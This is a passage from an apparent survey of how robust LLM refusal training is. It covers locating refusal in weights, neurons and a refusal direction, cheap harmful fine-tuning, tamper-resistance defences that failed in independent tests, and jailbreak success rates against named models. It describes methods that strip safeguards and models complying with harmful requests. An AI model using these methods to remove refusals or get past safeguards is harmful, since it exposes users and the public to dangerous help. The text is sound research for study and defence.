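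The blocks also affected one another. Layers 16 to 19 alone produced at most 7 refusals, yet adding them to layers 8 to 11 raised the total from 13 to 29. Refusals peaked at 64 with six of the seven blocks in place and fell to 61 with all seven.

The results for depth also differed between the two pairs. In the RealSafe pair, the second half of the network transferred more refusal than the first. In the Llama pair, the first half produced 18 refusals out of 30 on one benchmark and the second half produced none. There is suggestive evidence that the middle layers play a special role, but most of the refusal behaviour did not transfer with them.

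### Deleting weights

Pruning, or setting weights to zero, is the usual test of parameter sparsity. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried this on two Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight *w* by

$$\left|\,w\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\right|$$

where *L* measures how badly the model predicts a given set of answers. The score estimates how much those predictions would change if *w* were zero. The team calculated it once for refusals of harmful requests and once for answers to ordinary instructions.

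Deleting the weights that scored highest for refusal badly damaged the model's general performance, cutting its average accuracy on six standard tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. The team therefore kept any weight that also scored highly for ordinary answers. With that restriction, deleting less than 3 per cent of the weights stopped nearly all refusals and left accuracy above 0.5. The team calls these weights "neurons", though each is a single entry in a table of weights.

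Such weights probably do not form a fixed region. Li and colleagues repeated the scoring with ten sets of harmful requests and divided the number of weights selected every time by the number selected at least once. A fixed region would give a ratio of 1. The ratio was 0.28 to 0.46 with the score used above, and 0.55 to 0.72 with another score based on the size of a weight and of its inputs. When they excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary answers, the ratios fell to between 0.15 and 0.37.

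Even the lowest of these is far above chance, because ten random selections of a few per cent of the weights would have almost none in common. The results are consistent with a core of weights shared by all the selections, while the other weights selected depend on the data.

### Freezing the chosen weights during fine-tuning

If refusal depended only on a small set of weights, freezing those weights should preserve it during further training. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instructions. After 10 examples, the model complied with 53 per cent of harmful requests when no weights were frozen and 23 per cent when about two-thirds were frozen. After 100 examples, the rates were 94 and 89 per cent. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights.

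*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reported better results from freezing whole layers. Models fine-tuned this way gave far fewer harmful answers than fully fine-tuned models and did about as well on the new task. Lee and colleagues then tested the same four models, with the same layers frozen, against 100 harmful examples. Refusal rates fell from over 92 per cent to between 0 and 19 per cent, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well.

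They also froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, which include the depth at which patching had restored refusal. The same attack still removed the refusals, and patching now restored them only at layer 27 or 28. Patching had correctly located the damage from the first attack, but when those layers were frozen, the attack did its damage in later layers. The freeze did help against small amounts of harmful data, since Llama still refused after ten harmful examples, though not after 25.

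### Attention heads and single neurons

Other researchers have disabled larger units, such as attention heads. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) searched for the heads whose loss most weakened refusals in two early chat models. The results depended partly on how a head was disabled. One method had a clear effect on individual requests but very little across a whole dataset.

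Huang and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), also found that refusal relied on a small subset of attention heads. Nguyen and colleagues put the number at about 50 in Llama models. As a remedy, Huang and colleagues propose a form of dropout, which switches off units at random during training so that others learn to do the same work.

An attention head may contribute little to refusal even if its activations distinguish harmful from harmless instructions. For more than half the heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, Wei and colleagues could make this distinction with over 95 per cent accuracy from a single head's activations. Yet for the same loss of general ability, deleting the most accurate heads weakened refusals less than deleting individual weights selected by their scoring method.

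Estimates of the number of MLP neurons responsible for safety behaviour have fallen quickly. Chen and colleagues (2024) attributed over 90 per cent of safety behaviour to about 5 per cent of MLP neurons. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, bypassed refusal by controlling the value of one neuron (a single number inside an MLP) while the model ran. Seven Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, then answered an average of 92 per cent of harmful requests coherently and without refusing.

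The simplest version of the intervention lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by almost nine percentage points. A version that adjusted to each request lowered them by less than one point and worked nearly as well.

The experimenters pushed the neuron's activation well past zero, in the opposite direction from its usual response to harmful requests, rather than just switching it off. Changing one neuron this way is evidently enough to stop a refusal, but this doesn't mean that the refusal is stored there. In Qwen3-14B, changing any one of three neurons was enough, so none of them can be the only place that matters.

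In the four Qwen models with available base versions, the chosen neuron responded differently to harmful and harmless requests even before alignment. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that safety training connects existing neurons to refusal instead of creating new ones.

### Removing a direction

A refusal direction is a pattern across the whole residual stream, so no single neuron contains it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one by subtracting a model's average activations on 128 harmless instructions from its average activations on 128 harmful ones. They did this for every layer and several token positions, and kept the direction that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects.

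With that direction scaled to length 1 and written as r̂, removing it from the activations *x* means computing

$$x' = x-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}x)$$

The term in brackets is the amount of *x* that lies along r̂. In two dimensions, if *x* is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from the models' activations at every layer and token sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in all of them. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model asked about the health benefits of yoga replied that such information could be dangerous. Because the experiment could both reduce and cause refusals, it is much stronger evidence that the direction affects refusal than a probe that only predicts it.

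However, averaging over all harmful requests always produces a single direction, even if refusal has several. Zong and colleagues cite Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found several directions that can control refusal. Kazemi and colleagues cite Joad and colleagues (2026), who found that different kinds of refusal have different directions, though these act as a shared control.

The effect also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that come with a model. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama-2 7B, 22.6 per cent of harmful requests succeeded with the default system prompt and 79.9 per cent without it. The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen model of the same size.

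Restoring the refusal direction also does not always restore refusal. Lee and colleagues added it back to the damaged layers of their fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and recovered few refusals, although copying the full activations had worked. The direction can control refusal in an intact model even if a damaged model has lost more than that direction.

### Location, sparsity and rank in one matrix

An experimenter can also remove the direction permanently by editing the weights. For each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

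$$W' = W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$$

This changes each matrix in a simple way, but the matrices that write to the residual stream contain over a third of the parameters in Llama-3 8B. Removing a "single direction" therefore changes many weights throughout the network.

A change to a weight matrix is simpler when its rank is lower. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the change can move the matrix's output. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries.

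| Change to the matrix | Entries altered | Share of entries | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row | 4,096 | 0.024% | 1 |
| The diagonal | 4,096 | 0.024% | 4,096 |
| Removing one direction | Up to 16,777,216 | Up to 100% | 1 |

A row and the diagonal have the same number of entries, but changing one row affects only one number in the output, while changing every entry on the diagonal affects all 4,096 independently. Removing a direction can alter every entry in the matrix, yet the change still has rank one. The figures in the table would be the same whether any of these changes were made in the first layer or the last, so location, sparsity and rank are independent of one another.

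Wei and colleagues reported that about 3 per cent of weights and 2.5 per cent of ranks were critical for safety. These percentages measure different things. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 3 per cent of the entries is about 500,000 weights, and a change to them could have full rank. A change confined to 2.5 per cent of the ranks, or about 100, could alter all 16.8 million entries.

### Late layers and small edits

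The network runs through all its layers for every token, so a late layer acts late in the calculation of each token, whether it is the first in the response or the two-hundredth. A refusal that depends on late layers is not a more deeply held disposition.

Late layers are also not especially hard to tamper with. Lee and colleagues let an attacker with 100 harmful examples change only the last four layers, and refusal fell to 16 per cent or less in five of their six models. When the attacker could change only the first four, refusal fell to 32 per cent or less in all six.

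A small edit that stops refusals may also reveal little about what else produces them, since removing one necessary part is enough to stop them. To find out whether a component produces refusal by itself, a researcher has to put it into a model that doesn't refuse. Zong and colleagues did this with their hybrid models. The best single block of MLP weights produced 13 refusals out of 100, and all the MLP weights together produced 61. Stopping refusals seems to take a far smaller edit than producing them, though the comparison is loose because the single-neuron experiments used other models.

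## Testing whether safety training survives fine-tuning

To stop a model refusing by editing its weights or activations, an attacker first has to find the right ones. Fine-tuning avoids that work, because the training algorithm changes whichever weights reduce the model's errors on the new examples. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. The useful measurement is therefore how much safety a model loses for a given amount of training. For a budget *b*, one can write the worst result as

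$$H(b)=\max_{a\in A(b)} h(\theta_a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(\theta_a)\ge 0.9\,c(\theta_0)$$

*A*(*b*) is the set of fine-tuning runs within the attacker's budget *b*, θ<sub>*a*</sub> is the model that run *a* produces, and θ<sub>0</sub> is the model before fine-tuning. The function *h* measures harmfulness and *c* measures general capability. This version allows the model to lose up to a tenth of its capability. Plotted against *b*, the result is a curve that stays low up to a larger budget for a more resistant model. Most studies report only one or two points on this curve.

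The fine-tuning budget can be measured in examples, training steps or money, and the choice of unit can make it look very different in size. A step is one update of the weights, computed from a batch of examples. Five passes over ten examples, all in one batch, take five steps, while three passes over 9,000 examples in batches of eight take 3,375. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether collecting the training data is much of an obstacle.

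The kind of data matters too. Besides the harmful pairs and harmless company logs in the Larch example, a developer might use data that trains a model to be more helpful by rewarding it for completing tasks.

### Ten harmful examples

The best-known result comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained two models, both now long out of date, on small sets of harmful requests and answers. GPT-4 then rated the models' responses to 330 other harmful instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses rated 5.

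| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example attack took five training steps on Llama-2 and cost less than 20 cents on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Both curves rise almost vertically and then flatten, so most refusals disappeared with the smallest amounts of fine-tuning tested. The paper inferred that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

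Fine-tuning on ten examples that taught the models to adopt an obedient persona, but contained no harmful content, raised the rate to 87.3 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 72.1 per cent for Llama-2. OpenAI's moderation system flagged none of the examples.

### Erosion from harmless data

Ordinary training data did less damage. After one pass over Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama-2. Larger weight updates and smaller batches generally raised the rate further, but extra passes over the data did not always raise it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that newer models also lost a substantial amount of safety when trained on school mathematics problems, though less than when trained on harmful data.

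Two harmless datasets of the same size can affect safety differently. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) chose three sets of 3,000 examples from Dolly, another harmless instruction set. They chose one set at random and the other two by gradient size, a measure of how strongly each example affects the weights. Fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model raised its attack success rate from 2.1 per cent to 5.8 per cent with middling gradients, 12.7 per cent with random examples and 18.4 per cent with the largest gradients. The largest-gradient examples were mainly short-answer tasks, which call for terse answers where the model usually gives long ones. A mismatch of format can therefore weaken safety even when the content is harmless.

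Some harmless requests may be risky to train on for a different reason. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) uses harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, and examines when training the model to answer them also makes it answer harmful ones. This effect is plausible if models treat requests that only sound dangerous much like requests that are dangerous, as some of the evidence on mistaken refusals suggests.

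Researchers disagree about why harmless data has this effect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) lists earlier explanations based on a few unusual examples, aggressive training settings or the shape of the loss function around the aligned model. It argues instead that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the network that directs harmful requests to a refusal, which would also explain why alignment can be recovered. Bach and colleagues favour elasticity, a tendency to drift back towards pretrained behaviour. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* found that when harmful examples were mixed into a model's training data, its confidence in refusal-related words fell along with its safety.

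### TamperBench: 21 models and nine attacks

The 2023 experiments used a few fixed training recipes, but a model that resists one recipe may fail against another. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched for the worst result instead. It tested 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including base models, post-trained models and five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra defences.

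Six of the nine attacks fine-tune a model on harmful data, sometimes in other languages or in combination with jailbreak prompts. Two fine-tune it on harmless data. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights. For each attack on each model, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10 per cent of its original value. The StrongREJECT judge scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

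Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The worst cases for undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The strongest attack, which combined fine-tuning with a jailbreak that sets a model's objectives against each other, averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data averaged 0.82, and LoRA, which uses less compute by training small added matrices, averaged 0.81, so an attacker would gain little from the more elaborate method. Fine-tuning on harmless data again did much less damage, averaging 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.85 for the malicious attacks.

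In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, both higher than the scores of the 8B models from the same families after harmful LoRA training.

The limit on lost capability substantially affects these results. When Hossain and colleagues let the search maximise harmfulness without this limit, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59 to 18 per cent. The resulting model might agree to every request but be of little use to someone planning harm.

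TamperBench is strong evidence that determined attackers can remove refusals from models of this kind. It is weaker evidence of how refusals decline with more fine-tuning, because the worst of 40 trials does not show the minimum training needed to remove them.

### Opposite results in Llama-3 and Qwen3

The post-trained Qwen3 models were slightly harder to corrupt than their base versions, as one might expect, since base models have little safety behaviour to remove. Across the malicious attacks, the average score was 0.76 for the post-trained Qwen3-4B and 0.84 for its base model, and the other sizes showed a similar pattern. In the Llama-3 family, however, the post-trained models usually ended up more harmful than their base models, clearly so at one billion parameters but only marginally at three and eight billion.

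This is partly because StrongREJECT scores the quality of harmful answers as well as whether the model refuses. Suppose that two models each answer nine out of ten harmful requests, and the judge gives one model's answers 0.9 and the other's 0.7. Their averages are 0.81 and 0.63, although they refuse equally often. Hossain and colleagues found something like this in Llama-3, where the base and post-trained models refused at similar rates after the attacks, but the post-trained models seemed to give better answers to harmful requests. In Qwen3, the post-trained models refused more often and gave worse answers to harmful requests.

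Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions well, as well as to refuse harmful requests. The model keeps the first skill after the attack, which helps the attacker. The Llama-3 result therefore does not mean that safety training made refusals easier to remove. A study of fine-tuning resistance should report refusal rates and answer quality separately, because either can change a single harmfulness score.

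### Training against simulated attacks

If ordinary safety training is so easy to undo, developers could try to train a model in advance to withstand fine-tuning. The most discussed method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced. It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The developer makes a copy, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how unsafe it has become. The developer then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would leave a safer copy, and repeats the whole cycle many times with different simulated attacks. In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

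$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term measures how unsafe the model is, on average, after a simulated attack. Ordinary safety training would use θ in place of attack(θ). The second term penalises the loss of ordinary abilities, and the two λs set the balance between the two terms. Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the attacked model would take a great deal of computation, so TAR computes the change that would make the attacked copy safer and applies it to the original.

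The choice of safety measure was crucial. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error, but the model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attack recovered. For dangerous knowledge, training the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about its next token worked better.

The paper reports that safeguards built this way withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning in tests with up to 26 simulated adversaries. An earlier version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps.

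### What independent tests found

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the original attacks on a published TAR model, using the original code. The model was supposed to have lost dangerous biological knowledge, and before any attack it scored about 25 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice test, no better than guessing. The TAR team had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45 per cent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds. In the best run of each attack, the model scored over 60 per cent, close to its accuracy before TAR.

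Their measurements also suggested why the defence had seemed to work. The first few training steps produced very large updates that disrupted the attack. When the researchers made these early updates smaller, the attack succeeded consistently. TAR had apparently made fine-tuning unstable, and ordinary methods of stabilising training defeated the defence.

The original evaluation used 28 adversaries, but 20 of them applied the same kind of fine-tuning to the same biology dataset with different settings. The original paper also averaged the results over these adversaries, which hid the worst case.

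These headline claims were about dangerous knowledge, and relearning it raises separate questions. For refusals, the original paper had reported only marginal gains. Hossain and colleagues later found that the TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a worst-case harmfulness 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. Before any attack, however, it scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Defences of this type can also fail without any fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that attacks without fine-tuning raised success rates from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent.

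Defences other than TAR also tend to prove much less durable in independent tests than in the papers that introduce them. According to Casper and colleagues, these papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best result in tests by outside teams is several hundred steps.

### How the budget changes the verdict

Even a correctly measured defence may fail when the attacker keeps training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tracked this over the course of training. They applied six defences to each of four models, then trained every defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps at three learning rates, which set the size of each update. They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points along the way.

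All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of fine-tuning than at the start, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. The increases ranged from a negligible 0.022 to 0.520. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, where the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

One exception was the VAA defence on the Zephyr model, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069, but VAA had already reduced Zephyr's capability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. With another defence, CTRAP, the attack on Zephyr raised harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 but cut capability by about 13 per cent. Whether CTRAP counts as broken there depends on how much capability loss the attacker will accept. A 10 per cent limit would have excluded that final result.

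Zloczower and colleagues argue that the general pattern arises because the developer has to choose a defence before releasing the weights, while the attacker chooses a budget afterwards. All 15 defences they surveyed are designed to resist a limited form of attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. The experiment used only one attack dataset and a single run in each condition. Its 3,375 steps are also a finite budget, so VAA might still fail on Zephyr in a longer attack.

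One response is to simulate longer attacks during training, but this takes a lot of compute with TAR, which runs a new attack for every update of the defended model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights and reuses that change over many updates. The table shows how often a small Qwen2.5 model complied with harmful requests from one benchmark after full fine-tuning on two harmful datasets.

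| Preparation before the attack | Attack with BeaverTails data | Attack with Toxic-DPO data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 76.1% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 71.4% |

PATCHER gave considerable protection against fine-tuning on the first dataset but very little against fine-tuning on the second, so anyone claiming that it resists fine-tuning would need to specify the dataset. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training on both.

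Limited protection can still be useful. Hossain and colleagues also tested a weak attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2 per cent of the data was harmful, which is closer to what might happen by accident. Carefully tuning a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but no version of the defence kept harmfulness below 0.82 under full-strength harmful LoRA training. Qi and colleagues recommend stating such limits openly, as safe manufacturers do. A TL-15 rating, for example, means that a safe has withstood 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a restricted set of common tools.

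### Safety gains that persisted in agents

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), first released in March 2026, suggests a different conclusion. The study tested models that carry out tasks with simulated tools. Most of the 144 tasks, from a benchmark called ToolEmu, are legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. In one, the user asks for an increase in a patient's medication but does not give the new dose. A careful agent looks for more information or asks the user instead of guessing. Other language models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

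Plaut expected to find safe models that became less safe with helpfulness training. Instead, all four open models in the study behaved unsafely from the start, usually by acting at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore trained them for safety first, using direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse attempts, and then trained them for helpfulness in the same way. The measure of persistence is

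$$\text{persistence}=\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}}-S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

where each *S* is the safety score after the training named. If the score were 1.0 after helpfulness training only, 2.5 after safety training only and 2.26 after both in turn, persistence would be 1.26 divided by 1.5, or 84 per cent. This was in fact the average across the four models, both at the usual strength of training and at a more aggressive one. Individual results ranged from 64 to 105 per cent, and Plaut suggests that values above 100 may be noise.

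This looks like the opposite of the TamperBench result, but the two studies have little in common.

| | Malicious fine-tuning in TamperBench | Plaut's helpfulness training |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Harmful requests with compliant answers | Pairs of attempts at a task, with the more helpful one preferred |
| Setting | Single replies to a user | Tasks with several steps and simulated tools |
| Behaviour measured | Refusing harmful requests | Avoiding risky actions, mostly on legitimate requests |
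| Safety training under test | The original developer's, sometimes with added defences | Plaut's own, on similar tasks just beforehand |
| Choice of training settings | A search for the most harmful result | Fixed in advance, with no adversary |

The most important difference is probably the training data. Every harmful example in TamperBench directly contradicts refusal. In Plaut's data, helpfulness scores had almost no correlation with safety scores, so the training did little to encourage recklessness. The absence of an adversary cannot be the whole explanation, because chat models fine-tuned on Alpaca lost some of their refusals without anyone attacking them. Training Plaut's safer agents on deliberately reckless attempts would show how much their safety depended on the later training being mild.

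Another possible explanation, which Plaut doubts but has not ruled out, is that the helpfulness training was ineffective. When Plaut reversed the order, an average of only 4 to 11 per cent of the gains in helpfulness survived safety training, as one would expect if the safety training were much stronger. The study also covers only one benchmark, one training method and four models well behind the state of the art. Plaut presents it as a new line of analysis and says it does not contradict the work on chat models.

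### What the cost of removal can show

A fine-tuning test estimates how much money and time someone would need to remove a model's safeguards. This estimate is central to a developer's decision about whether to publish the model's weights. If removal takes a few dollars and an afternoon, the developer should assess the model's dangers as if the refusals were already gone. The estimate has little bearing on what users can do if they can reach the model only through a company's website and cannot fine-tune it.

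The rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning also does not measure how the model behaves when nobody tampers with it. Before the 2023 attacks, Llama-2 gave the most harmful type of answer to 0.3 per cent of the test instructions. That measurement is still correct for the original model, because fine-tuning produced a different model, with different weights, that gave such answers 80 per cent of the time. A defence against fine-tuning can even make a model less safe in some respects before anyone attacks it. Qi and colleagues found that the published TAR model answered some harmful questions that the original Llama-3 would have refused.

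Later training can easily remove other behaviours too. In Plaut's experiments, safety training erased most of the agents' earlier gains in helpfulness, even though those gains were real. To argue that refusals are unusually superficial, a researcher would have to show that they disappear faster than other behaviours learned with a similar amount of training.

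## Testing refusal against adversarial prompts

A company can prevent the attacks described so far by keeping a model's weights on its own servers and not offering fine-tuning, but users can still write prompts meant to get around the model's refusals. Adversarial-prompt resistance is how well the model keeps refusing harmful requests when an attacker can only give it text.

Some attacks use an algorithm to optimise a string of apparent gibberish, which is added to the prompt. The best-known algorithm, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), repeatedly swaps tokens in the string to make a chosen reply more probable. It needs access to the model's weights, though a string optimised on one model sometimes works on another. Other attacks use ordinary language to paraphrase the request, set it in a role play or give it a respectable purpose. Encoding attacks put the request into a cipher or another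 language that the model can read. Multi-turn attacks spread it across a conversation so that no single message looks alarming.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails against such prompts. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly and following instructions as well as for refusing, and a prompt can be written so that refusing conflicts with the other two. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may be able to interpret a request written in a form that it never learned to refuse.

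They tested their attacks on 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and labelled the responses by hand. Newer models have long since replaced both models in the table.

| Attack | Does it dictate how the reply opens? | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an enthusiastic opening | Yes | 22% | 0% |
| Ask for the opening "Hello!" | Yes, but neutrally | 6% | 0% |
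| Forbid the usual words of refusal | It rules out refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Surround the request with unrelated ones | No | 44% | 47% |
| Encode the request and the answer in Base64 | No | 34% | 38% |
| Best of 28 attacks for each request | – | 100% | 100% |

Asking for an enthusiastic opening resembles prefilling, except that the model generates the opening itself and can refuse to. On GPT-4, this attack worked much better than asking for "Hello!" as the opening, as the early-token account of shallow alignment would predict. It never worked on Claude v1.3, but attacks using unrelated requests and Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, often worked.

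Early-token shallowness can explain why a harmful answer continues once it has begun, but not why the model failed to start with a refusal when nothing in the prompt dictated the opening. One possible explanation is mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model did not treat the disguised request as one to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* later provided some support for this, reporting that a Llama model's activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the start of a reply and became easy to separate only at assistant headers inserted later in the reply.

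The two causes can also combine. On GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded 9 per cent of the time, encoding only the answer 6 per cent, and encoding both 34 per cent. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt inferred that the partly written answer also influences whether the model refuses.

Their account is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for these failures as not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that mismatched generalisation is supported by the success of attacks combining several techniques that the model can resist individually. Combinations were also the strongest attacks in 2023. However, combining techniques may make a request less familiar and also increase the pressure to be helpful, so the success of these attacks does not isolate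 one cause.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt also warned that greater capability could create new weaknesses. For example, GPT-3.5 usually could not follow requests encoded in Base64, so the attack that worked on GPT-4 mostly produced confused replies from GPT-3.5.

### Three recent Claude models

Encodings have since become much less effective against frontier models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, using an uncensored open-weight model to write the adaptive and persuasive prompts. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

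| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encodings and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

In the tree search, the attacker model tries several prompts, reads the replies and develops the most promising prompts for up to three rounds. The persuasive rewording uses no feedback, but it worked almost as well against Fable 5.1.

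Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models, so resistance did not improve with every release. Franco used a newer attacker model against it, which may account for part of the difference. But a stronger attacker would not explain why tree search succeeded less often on child-safety requests against Fable 5.1 (5.5 per cent) than against Fable 5 (10.2 per cent). The models also had different weak points. Persuasion and tree search together succeeded on 45.6 per cent of attempts about psychological manipulation against Fable 5.1, while Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7 per cent.

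Franco also read a random sample of the persuasion responses from Fable 5.1 that all five judges had rated harmful. About a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language and then supplied the requested content. One reply declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the tactics as things to recognise. A forced refusal opening kept most of the base models' answers safe in the 2024 experiments, but these replies show that such an opening does not guarantee a safe answer when the prompt gives the model a reason to continue.

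Fable 5 returned an empty reply to nearly 44 per cent of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 9 per cent for Opus 4.8. Counting only attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1 per cent against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search came mostly from these empty replies. Under persuasion, Fable 5 remained far ahead whether or not empty replies were counted. Empty replies still protect users, and excluding them may be unfair to Fable 5, because the prompts that a cautious model does answer may be the best disguised ones.

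### What the judge counts as success

The same responses can give very different success rates depending on how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. For Opus 4.8, persuasion and tree search together had a success rate of 10.4 per cent if one of Franco's five judges was enough, 5.8 per cent if four had to agree and 1.4 per cent if all five did. Opus 4.8 looked less resistant than Fable 5.1 when one judge was enough, but more resistant when all five had to agree.

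Automated judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under attack. On a balanced sample of these, four widely used automated judges were correct only slightly more than half the time. The study included only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals, so the judges would do better on a model's full output. But flagged responses are the ones counted as successes in a reported attack success rate.

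Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the effect of judge errors as

$$\text{expected measured rate}=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. Suppose a model fulfils 1 per cent of harmful requests, and the judge has a TPR of 90 per cent and an FPR of 5 per cent. The measured rate is 0.9 plus 4.95, or about 5.9 per cent, and most of it comes from false positives. Their share of the measured rate grows as the true rate falls.

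### How repeated attempts change the result

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

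This calculation assumes that earlier failures do not change the odds and that every request has the same 1 per cent chance of success. Either assumption can be false even when the measured average is 1 per cent. In each row of the following table, a single attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time on average.

| How vulnerability is spread over requests | Requests fulfilled at least once in 100 attempts |
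|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 1% of the time | 63% |
| Half succeed 2% of the time, the rest never | 43% |
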